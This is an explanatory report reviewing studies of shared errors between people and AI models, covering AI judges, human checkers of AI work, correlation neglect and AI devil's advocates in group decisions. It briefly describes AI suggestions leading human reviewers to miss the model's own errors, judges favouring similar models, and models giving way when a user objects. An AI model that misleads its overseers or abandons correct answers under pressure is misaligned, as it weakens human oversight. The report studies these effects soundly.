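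Mixing four different Claude models removed the excess shared errors, but not those that came from players all the models found hard to read. The mixed teams misread a player together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for teams of Opus copies, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average.

### Accurate people also fail together

Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern in forecasting, where skill varies and forecasts can eventually be checked against events. They used Good Judgment Project records of forecasts by 6,608 people on 497 resolved questions. Three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

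The best forecasters' errors overlapped the most compared with what chance would produce at their level of accuracy. The researchers ranked people on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of the questions, about twenty times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent.

The overlap was even larger when people labelled small pictures. Three people were all wrong about the same picture 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, presumably because most of the pictures are easy and a few are hard for anyone to recognise.

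### When the judge shares the mistake

If an AI judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it will approve every mistake it shares. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. A challenger that worked this way would miss shared errors and raise false alarms about work better than its own.

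Goel and colleagues used a more realistic procedure. Nine AI judges read written answers from a range of models to 8,707 questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was right. The researchers had also given the models a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure how accurate each model was and how similar it was to the judge. On that version, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and a small Qwen model from Alibaba got 41%. But when Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged the written answers, it marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of the Llama model's.

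All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate judges resemble accurate models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

Similar models may also write in a similar style, so this experiment can't prove that the judges were lenient because they shared the mistakes. But style couldn't have affected the test by Kim and colleagues, because the judge only compared one chosen option with another. Together, the two studies make shared mistakes a likely cause, even if style contributes.

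### Where people and models differ

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with models on 3,957 questions from eight sets, most of them related to checking the work of AI systems. In one set, people had to decide whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, and in another, whether a household robot should carry out a task. Other sets covered facts about different cultures, logic puzzles and which of two replies a user had preferred.

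The researchers hired 416 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Three people answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The researchers compared these answers mainly with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they were not right about the same questions:

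| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

People and a model were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their mistakes had been independent. On the questions reserved for testing, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they fall on exactly the same questions. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60.

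People were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight sets. In the code reviews by Xiang and colleagues, the more capable model was the better reviewer. Capability evidently isn't enough to predict whether a person or a model will review better, because a person can make more mistakes overall and still be right more often in the cases a model gets wrong.

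Someone who could always choose the right source when people and Sonnet disagreed would score 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. Some of that gain comes from lucky guesses that nobody could have recognised as right, because about half of the questions in this study had only two options. On a two-option question, a coin flip has a 50% chance of being right when a model is wrong. If Sonnet were right on 65.3% of such questions, someone who could always choose correctly between Sonnet and the coin would score about 82.7%.

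The evidence is better that people and Sonnet got different kinds of question right. Among clearly described household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused 2 that people accepted. But Sonnet accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. People were more cautious, which made them better at the unsafe tasks and worse at the safe ones. A developer might get some of the same benefit by making the model more cautious.

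In one group of conversations about insider trading, by contrast, Sonnet was more suspicious than people were. It wrongly accused the assistant of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly, while people did so in 2 cases that Sonnet judged correctly. However, Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

Some differences depended on the form of the questions. In the cultural set, people marked each of several proposed answers true or false, and nearly all questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. Telling the model to choose only one answer might therefore have fixed many of the errors a human checker would catch.

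To exclude tasks that models had almost mastered, Shi and colleagues kept only those on which a trial model scored below 70%. A person can add much less when a model is already right 96% of the time. The unassisted raters may also have had outside help, because the researchers forbade it only in the robot task and don't know whether raters searched the web. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to difficult questions and ordinary raters, but not to routine work or experts.

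### Fewer corrections with AI help

Shi and colleagues then studied people who had help from AI. In one method, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's ranking and confidence, hoping that people would weigh the alternatives instead of accepting the first.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But this small change conceals two larger ones. People did better on questions that Sonnet got right, and much worse on those it got wrong. For every 1,000 questions, the results work out roughly as follows:

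| | Right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The share of Sonnet's errors that people got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet had answered correctly and lost 56 on questions it had got wrong, so their total score barely changed. They became less useful for catching Sonnet's mistakes, though, because the 56 lost answers were corrections that nobody else supplied. Even someone who could always choose correctly between a person's answer and Sonnet's would now score about 72%, instead of 78%.

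The second method gave a similar result. Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the share of questions Gemini got wrong that people answered correctly fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In the cultural set, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so most people were checking a nearly complete form instead of supplying what the model lacked.

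Showing people alternatives didn't help much either. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in the deception set and 16% in the set about users' preferences. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, but they may have found the reasons for the wrong answer more persuasive.

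In one example, a user had asked whether music could have bad effects, and people had to decide which of two replies the user preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these effects resembled those in a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and all three people who judged without AI chose it. Sonnet ranked the other reply first, on the grounds that the question about the film was out of place, and all three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions made the same choice as Sonnet. Neither they nor Sonnet had access to the earlier conversation, in which the film may well have come up.

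The researchers ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. In the robot task, only 11 people worked without AI, while 43 used Gemini's method. However, a less capable group should have done worse on all the questions. The groups with AI did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following it.

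The suggestions also didn't always match the answers Shi and colleagues compared them with. In two of the sets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. This may explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions. But both methods improved accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set about when to treat groups of people differently. A randomized trial with the same model in both roles would give a more reliable estimate of the effect.

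### Choosing between a person and a model

An organisation could avoid letting a model influence people by collecting their answers and the model's separately, then choosing the better source for each question. It would have to predict which source was right without knowing the answer. Shi and colleagues tried several rules based on how confident the person and the model were. One measure of the model's confidence was how often it repeated its answer when asked five times.

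Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. This was true even though the best rule for each combination was picked after the results were known. Some rules helped a little. On the questions reserved for testing, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and the best combination of Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0%. Perfect choices between the two would have scored 79.1%.

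The main difficulty is that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, Sonnet expressed more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three people was a weaker guide, at 64%.

Models can also be consistently wrong. In 39 of the unsafe household tasks, people were right but Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer. One rule always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. In the sets on safety and deception, several rules all missed the same roughly 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% in the other sets.

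Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. Assigning questions this way did no better on average than using the AI alone. A person is most useful when the model is confidently wrong, and neither the model's confidence nor the question itself reliably identifies those cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong by treating an AI's agreement with her as new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of this mistake called correlation neglect, which means treating two overlapping sources as independent.

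In their medical example, 100 people in a population of 100,000 have a disease. A doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, which comes to 70 sick people and 999 healthy ones. A person she flags therefore has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease.

Now suppose an AI is exactly as accurate as the doctor and its mistakes are independent of hers. Both will flag the same 49 sick people but only about 10 of the same healthy ones, so someone they both flag has an 83% chance of having the disease.

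But if the AI reads the X-rays in the same way as the doctor, it may flag the same 70 sick people and 999 healthy ones. The chance that a person flagged by both is sick is then still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent will believe it is 83%.

Even a partial overlap in mistakes can cause trouble. If both still flag 49 sick people but make the same mistake about 100 healthy people instead of 10, the chance that someone they both flag is sick falls from 83% to 33%. The doctor can't work out this chance from her own accuracy and the AI's, because both are the same in every version of the example.

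Amin and colleagues describe the AI's effect as the value of its new information minus the harm done by using it badly. With perfect reasoning, extra information can't make decisions worse on average, because the person can ignore it if it adds nothing. But it can make them worse under correlation neglect, when the person treats overlapping information as independent. Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative test results and an AI bases its opinion on five of them. If she adds that opinion to her own, she counts those five results twice and the other five once. She has learned nothing new, and she is now more likely to go wrong if those five results are misleading.

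Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calculate when this harm begins. If a person fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap between its evidence and hers, a weak AI can reduce her accuracy once she already has more than half of its evidence. If the overlap is 90%, the AI makes her less accurate unless it has at least 80% as much evidence as she does. A person who trusts the AI less is partly protected, because she gives the repeated evidence less weight.

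In Kong and colleagues' data, however, people did not completely ignore the overlap, though they may have partly ignored it. The data came from an earlier experiment, ChatBench, in which people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and could change their own. The estimated overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was largest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

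The larger problem was that people gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight that a perfect reasoner would have given it. Correlation neglect is therefore a risk when people and AI use the same evidence, but it hasn't been shown to explain the poor results of human-AI teams in general.

### When a team does worse than its better member

In ChatBench, seeing an AI answer raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. People who worked with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4% on the same questions. People who worked with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

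When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues calculated that if people had followed a rule based on their own confidence and GPT-4o's known accuracy on each question, they would have adopted its answer 92% of the time and raised the team's score to 87.7%. A similar rule for Llama made the result worse. People had read Llama's reply, and judging its reasoning apparently worked better than following a rule based on only two numbers.

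These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, whose raters appeared to follow the AI too much. GPT-4o was much more accurate than the people in ChatBench, so they usually did worse when they kept their own answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, people and models were about equally accurate, so following the model introduced nearly as many errors as it removed. People can also trust an AI too little on average and still adopt some of its mistakes if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

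*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that human-AI teams performed worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. The teams beat both the person and the AI in only 30% of cases.

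Requiring a team to outperform its better member is a demanding standard. ChatBench's teams of people and GPT-4o would fail it, although AI help greatly improved people's accuracy. An organisation that can't let an AI decide alone, perhaps for legal reasons, should compare people with AI to people without it. Managers also seldom know in advance whether a person or an AI will be better at a new task, so they may be able to identify the better member only afterwards.

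The average also combines different tasks, people and systems, and all the studies are from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to what a particular team would achieve with a current model. It also doesn't show why a team failed. A doctor who ignores good advice from an AI can lower the average as much as one who accepts bad advice, but only the second has adopted the AI's mistake.

Radiology would be a good place to separate these causes, because doctors and AI can read the same images. Amin and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions and found that diagnoses sometimes got worse, because the radiologists combined the predictions imperfectly with their own information. Kong and colleagues say their method could estimate the overlap from such data, since it needs only the doctor's judgement with and without AI, the AI's own judgement and a reliable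 diagnosis, but they have not published such an estimate. Radiologists might share fewer mistakes with AI than ordinary raters do because they know things about patients that the images don't show, or they might share more if the AI learned from the same kinds of images and from other radiologists' diagnoses.

### Mistakes shared from the start and mistakes taken over

If a person and an AI both give a wrong answer, they may have made their mistakes independently, or the person may have copied the AI. The final answers look the same in both cases, so to tell which happened, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without seeing the AI's answer.

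The results for Sonnet give a rough idea of how common each is. For every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got 347 wrong. People without AI also got 220 of those wrong, and people with Sonnet's suggestions got 276 wrong. This divides the 276 joint errors into three parts:

- About 130 would have occurred by chance, given how often people and Sonnet are wrong.
- Another 90 or so were shared from the start, beyond what chance would produce, perhaps because the questions were hard or misleading for both.
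- The remaining 56 appeared only when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, and are probably mistakes they took over.

On this estimate, about a fifth of the errors people shared with Sonnet were ones they adopted from its suggestions. The true share may be higher, because 56 is a net figure. If Sonnet's suggestions also helped some people avoid mistakes, others must have adopted more than 56. The estimate also compares different groups of people, so it depends on the groups being similar.

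ChatBench used a better design because each person gave an answer before seeing the AI's. This shows whether someone switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one or had already made the same mistake. Without that first answer, a manager who finds a mistake in a report by a person and an AI can't tell whether the AI misled the person or both would have made the mistake independently.

Hiding Sonnet's suggestions would have prevented an estimated 56 errors but left the other 220. To prevent those, a team would need better evidence or a challenger who knows something that neither the people nor Sonnet know.

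People also seem to pick up mistakes from one another. In the Good Judgment data, Beaumaster and Schrater found that pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. For groups of three, the figure was 1.21. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. The forecasters may not have joined teams at random, so teammates may already have been similar. But the comparison suggests that seeing another person's conclusion spreads mistakes more than learning the same method does.

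Mistakes can also pass from people to AI. Amin and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that bases its recommendations partly on doctors' past decisions. If doctors have regularly overlooked a sign of disease, such a system may learn to overlook it too. A doctor who makes the same mistake could then ask the AI for a second opinion without revealing her own, and it would still agree with her.

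## Can a challenger expose mistakes that people and AI share?

Nobody has yet shown that a challenger can reliably expose mistakes that people and AI share. In the closest test so far, an AI devil's advocate made groups slightly more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce how often they followed wrong advice from another AI. AI facilitators have helped groups whose members collectively had the right facts. If neither the people nor the AI has a fact they need, a challenger probably has to bring it in from outside.

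### What would count as proof

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a challenger can catch errors that its doctors and its diagnostic AI both make. To identify those errors, it needs cases in which the correct diagnosis is now certain, and each doctor's judgement from before she saw the AI's. It should mix the cases that both got wrong with cases that both got right, and not tell the challenger which are which. It should then send a random half of the cases to the challenger and have doctors reconsider the rest for just as long without one, because doctors may correct some errors just by looking again.

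The hospital must count new errors as well as corrections, because counting only corrections would make a challenger that does more harm than good look like a success. Suppose each half contains 100 shared errors and 300 shared right answers. Doctors who only take a second look correct 10 errors and change 15 right answers to wrong ones, while doctors who face the challenger correct 25 and change 45. Compared with a second look alone, the challenger has added 15 corrections and 30 new errors.

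The trial also has to be fairly large. With 100 shared errors in each half, the hospital has only about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 10% to 25%. People and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 22% of Shi and colleagues' questions, so researchers using similar questions would need about 450 in each half to get 100 shared errors.

No study of AI challengers seems to meet this standard in full. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. The researchers recorded each person's judgement before showing the AI's, randomly chose which groups would face a challenger, and knew the true outcomes. But they report how often groups followed wrong advice overall, without separate results for groups that started with the same wrong answer as the AI.

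### Four AI devil's advocates

Chiang and colleagues asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The defendants were real people from a public dataset, and each profile listed eight facts, such as age, race, criminal record and current charge. An AI called RiskComp also made a prediction.

The researchers had deliberately given RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult crimes from its training data. RiskComp was right about 66% of all defendants in a separate test set, but only 48% of those in the left-out group. Participants practised on eight defendants and learned what had happened to each. RiskComp was right about six of them. None of the eight belonged to the left-out group, so participants had no chance to discover the blind spot.

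They then joined two strangers in a text chat to judge eight more defendants, including two from the left-out group. Each person made a prediction alone, saw RiskComp's, discussed the case and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision. The experiment was completed by 350 people in 120 groups.

In four of the five conditions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined the chat as a devil's advocate and argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the one most of the group had made at first. For each target, one version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more. The other, interactive version checked every message and questioned the writer's reasoning if the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the prediction being challenged.

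| Devil's advocate | Groups | Compared with the 24 groups that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Against the AI, interactive | 28 | Significantly more accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Against the AI, opening criticisms only | 28 | Followed correct AI advice more often, but not significantly (p = 0.062) |
| Against the majority, interactive | 17 | No significant difference |
| Against the majority, opening criticisms only | 23 | No significant difference |

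The one significant gain was small, at 0.135 standard deviations. That is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly one extra right decision for every two groups. The confidence interval ran from almost nothing to twice the estimated gain. The study also compared four versions with the same control group, so even if none of them worked, there was up to about a one in six chance of at least one result this strong.

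None of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The gain in accuracy came mainly from defendants like those in RiskComp's training data. For the group left out of that data, the interactive versions seemed to make people less willing to follow wrong advice, but the difference was too unreliable to count as an effect.

In one group, the devil's advocate did raise the right question by asking whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. But nobody in the chat could have known the answer, and GPT-3.5 had no information about the training data either. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a devil's advocate with this information might help groups recognise unfamiliar cases.

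### Why arguing against the AI did better

In a direct comparison, groups did slightly better when the devil's advocate opposed the AI than when it opposed the majority, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). Chiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to change the minds of a majority. People may also have felt less confident and less willing to talk when the devil's advocate attacked their own opinion. Discussions with the interactive versions were shorter when the devil's advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI.

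The two targets also lead to different arguments when RiskComp and the majority disagree. A devil's advocate that challenges the majority then argues for RiskComp's prediction, which is unhelpful if people already follow the AI too readily. The same researchers had earlier found that groups relied on wrong AI advice more than individuals did.

When RiskComp and the majority agree, however, both kinds of devil's advocate take the same side. If the shared prediction is that a man will reoffend, both argue that he won't. Every mistake that RiskComp shares with the majority is a case like this. The advantage of opposing the AI must therefore come from the cases in which people and RiskComp disagreed, or from the wording, since people may find it easier to hear that a computer is wrong than that they are. This advantage doesn't show that either target is better for exposing shared mistakes.

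The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest. On a five-point scale, people who faced the interactive devil's advocate against the AI rated their performance at 4.11, significantly lower than the 4.42 from people who saw only its opening criticisms. Compared with groups that had no devil's advocate, they also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 versus 4.41), and their discussions were about 200 words longer. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made people uncomfortable. A manager who chose a challenger by asking staff which meetings had gone well would probably have rejected the only version that helped.

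### Facts that one member already has

AI had a larger effect on group decisions in Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which the members had to pool what they knew to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate had the most exceptional ratings. Everyone knew four of the attributes, and each member also knew two that the others didn't.

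A third of the groups worked without help. In another third, each member had a private AI facilitator, and in the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. The facilitator didn't have access to the ratings or the right answer. After each new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible actions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the best action scored above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message to carry it out.

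| | Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private facilitator for each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| One facilitator for the group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Both increases were statistically significant, but they don't show that devil's advocacy works, because the researchers didn't measure its effect separately. Nearly all participants received a summary, and most also met a devil's advocate. Separating the effects would require giving some groups only summaries, some only encouragement and some only a devil's advocate.

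The messages suggest that better information sharing explains part of the gain. Members of each group held different facts about the best candidate, six in total across the group. Groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of these facts on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they chose as well as groups with a shared facilitator.

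Some of the gain may come from members agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so two correct votes counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement, which would be surprising if devil's advocacy were the main cause of the gain.

The experiment also didn't test groups whose members all start with the same wrong favourite. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three probably favoured the right candidate from the start. Córdova and colleagues note that a shared wrong favourite would make the task harder, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups hardly ever recovered from one. The facilitated groups also had no AI recommendation to accept or reject.

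Córdova and colleagues had less success with a similar facilitator. They report that it led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

### AI dissent in unequal groups

A group member who knows that a decision is wrong may be afraid to say so. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI could help. They put 96 people in Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, after instructions had steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one.

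Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument of its own after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell when an objection came from the junior.

| Average rating by juniors, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Junior's views passed on by the AI |
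|---|---|---|---|
| How safe they felt about disagreeing | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the decision process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having an AI that disagreed with the seniors, but felt worse when it anonymously passed on views they had sent it privately. Some had hoped that their opinions would carry more weight if the AI expressed them, but the seniors ignored them. One senior said he had paid little attention because the comments came from an AI.

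The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the juniors' objections would have corrected anything. Only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, and they were role-playing for an afternoon with no risk to their careers.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people were more satisfied when an AI supplied counterarguments. This is probably not separate evidence, because the two papers seem to share data. The 2025 paper describes 12 groups, and its juniors' safety ratings with the AI have exactly the same average and spread as those in the 2026 paper.

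### Telling a model to disagree

A developer might hope to avoid shared mistakes by telling a model to look for what people have missed. Byun and Wilder (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They compared the models' errors with those in 7,383 human forecasts of future events and in people's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They then tried several prompts intended to make the models' errors less like people's.

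The most successful prompt asked for contrarian reasoning. The table shows its effect on the correlation between the models' errors and people's, on the models' accuracy, and on the accuracy of a cautious formula that combined both sets of forecasts. The errors are average squared differences between forecast and result, so lower figures are better.

| | Ordinary prompt | Contrarian prompt |
|---|---|---|
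| Future events: correlation with people's errors | 0.963 | 0.498 |
| Future events: model's error | 0.451 | 0.216 |
| Future events: combined error (people alone: 0.154) | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments: correlation with people's errors | 0.216 | −0.338 |
| Survey experiments: model's error | 0.0285 | 0.0351 |
| Survey experiments: combined error (people alone: 0.00524) | 0.00510 | 0.00490 |

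The figures for people alone are from after a statistical correction for any consistent tendency to guess too high or too low.

The contrarian prompt made the models' errors much less like people's in both cases, but hardly improved the combined forecasts of future events. For the survey experiments, it made the models less accurate, but their errors now tended to go in the opposite direction from people's, so the two partly cancelled out. The combined error was about 6% lower than people's alone, compared with about 3% lower with the ordinary prompt.

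Other prompts had little effect or made the problem worse. When Byun and Wilder told a model to predict people's errors about future events and correct them, the correlation rose from 0.963 to 0.995. The correlation also rose, to 0.985, when they gave the model people's reasons and asked it to think differently. By their count, only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

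The very high correlations for future events may overstate how alike people and models think. If two forecasters answer 50% to every yes-or-no question, their errors will be identical even though neither has expressed an opinion. The errors are also surprisingly large. People's uncorrected forecasts had an error of 0.514, while always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions would give an error of 0.25. The survey experiments are probably a better guide because their results could take many values.

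Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person can safely use a forecast from an AI whose accuracy she doesn't know. If the AI's forecasts have at least some connection with the truth, and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the other way, she can always gain by adjusting her forecast slightly towards the new information in the AI's. If their errors tend to go the same way, a gain is certain only when

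shared error < AI's minimum link with the truth × share of the variation in her forecasts that is error

Here the shared error is the covariance between the forecaster's errors and the AI's, and the link is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she is prepared to assume. The more accurate her own forecasts are, the less shared error she can tolerate. Suppose the link is 0.5. If error accounts for 60% of the variation in her forecasts, she can tolerate a shared error of up to 0.30. If it accounts for only 20%, the limit is 0.10.

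The limit applies because she doesn't know how good the AI is. If she had a reliable record of its past forecasts and their outcomes, she could benefit from any new information in its forecasts, even if the AI shared many of her errors. Such a record may therefore help her more than a cleverly worded prompt.

In this study, a formula combined the forecasts, and nobody had to respond to the contrarian ones. If people had needed to respond, they might have ignored those forecasts or relied on them too much.

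### Why a new attitude may not be enough

A model instructed to disagree may argue for a different conclusion without any new information. The devil's advocate against RiskComp objected to every prediction, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate in the break-even rule were both 100%. If 22% of an AI's predictions are wrong, 22% of such a challenger's objections are right, so an objection doesn't help the group tell which predictions to change.

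Objections like these can still help if they make someone use information she already has, such as the missing fact in a hidden profile. The word "Wait" seems to have had a similar effect on the models in Tsui's experiments.

Suppose a couple and their friend wrongly believe that ferries run every day, and the AI that planned their trip made the same mistake. If the travellers tell the AI to attack the plan, it may object that the ferry is expensive, that the sea could be rough or that they might arrive late. They could discuss all of these objections sensibly and still turn up on a Sunday to find no ferry. The AI could correct the mistake by showing them the timetable, without taking an adversarial tone.

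Telling a challenger to disagree is most likely to expose a mistake that comes from careless reasoning or from a fact that somebody hasn't mentioned. It is much less likely to help when everyone has learned the same false claim. A team usually can't tell which kind of mistake it is dealing with, so it may be worth asking for objections first and then checking the assumptions that nobody questioned.

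### When the challenger is wrong

A challenger can also talk people out of a correct answer. Chiang and colleagues' experiment partly tests this danger. RiskComp was right about slightly more than half of the defendants that groups judged, so the devil's advocate against the AI argued for the wrong answer more than half the time. Yet groups that faced it were not significantly less likely to follow RiskComp's correct advice.

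This is reassuring only about a weak, clearly labeled challenger. Participants knew that an AI devil's advocate would join the chat, and its messages appeared beside a red skull. It sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that the profiles didn't contain, and some people made fun of it. When it suggested that one group look beyond a man's 19 prior crimes, a participant replied that there was no time to rethink. A current model would probably argue better, whether it was right or wrong.

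People might also be less careful with a challenger that has no such label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a way to test this. A person or a language model tries to persuade a decision-maker to choose a particular answer, which may be right or wrong. The decision-maker knows the persuader only as "an advisor". In the opening rounds, some advisors always argue for the right answer and others do so only half the time, so the decision-maker can learn how reliable their advisor is.

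Plausible arguments for wrong answers are a concern, since Sonnet's suggestions seemed to mislead people in Shi and colleagues' study. Sonnet was making suggestions rather than challenging anyone, but a mistaken challenger would also give people a believable reason to choose the wrong answer. If the AI that made the original recommendation also adopts the challenger's answer, as some models do when a user objects, the pass will have created a new mistake that the person and the AI share.

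### New data, a test or a specialist

Knowing about RiskComp's blind spot could help a group make more correct decisions. Among the defendants the researchers chose for the groups, RiskComp was right 62.5% of the time for familiar kinds of defendant and 37.5% of the time for the left-out kind. Each group judged six defendants of familiar kinds and two of the left-out kind. The table shows how many correct decisions a group could expect from each of three simple rules.

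| Rule | Six familiar defendants | Two from the left-out group | Total out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow RiskComp | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Always do the opposite | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Follow it except for the left-out group, then do the opposite | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |

The group would do worse if it obeyed a devil's advocate that always opposes the AI, but better if it knew where the AI fails. But the gain from the third rule depends partly on which defendants the researchers chose. In the larger test set, RiskComp was right for 48% of the left-out group, so reversing its predictions would be right for only 52%. It would make more sense to ignore RiskComp for those defendants and look for better evidence.

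Other results support the same conclusion, although none involved a mistake shared by people and AI. The statisticians who joined a medical journal's reviewers, the students who ran the railway-signalling programs and the debaters who quoted from short stories all supplied something the others lacked.

AI can also supply new evidence without recommending a decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence from methods that help them understand the AI, such as by explaining its answer or showing how certain it is. An explanation can reveal a bad argument, but if it relies on a factual error that the AI and the user share, a clear explanation may only make the error and the answer seem more convincing.

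*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system that searches published research for evidence for and against an AI's suggestion. A doctor using it may learn of a finding that neither she nor the AI had taken into account. She still has to judge whether the finding applies to her patient, and the research may be wrong.

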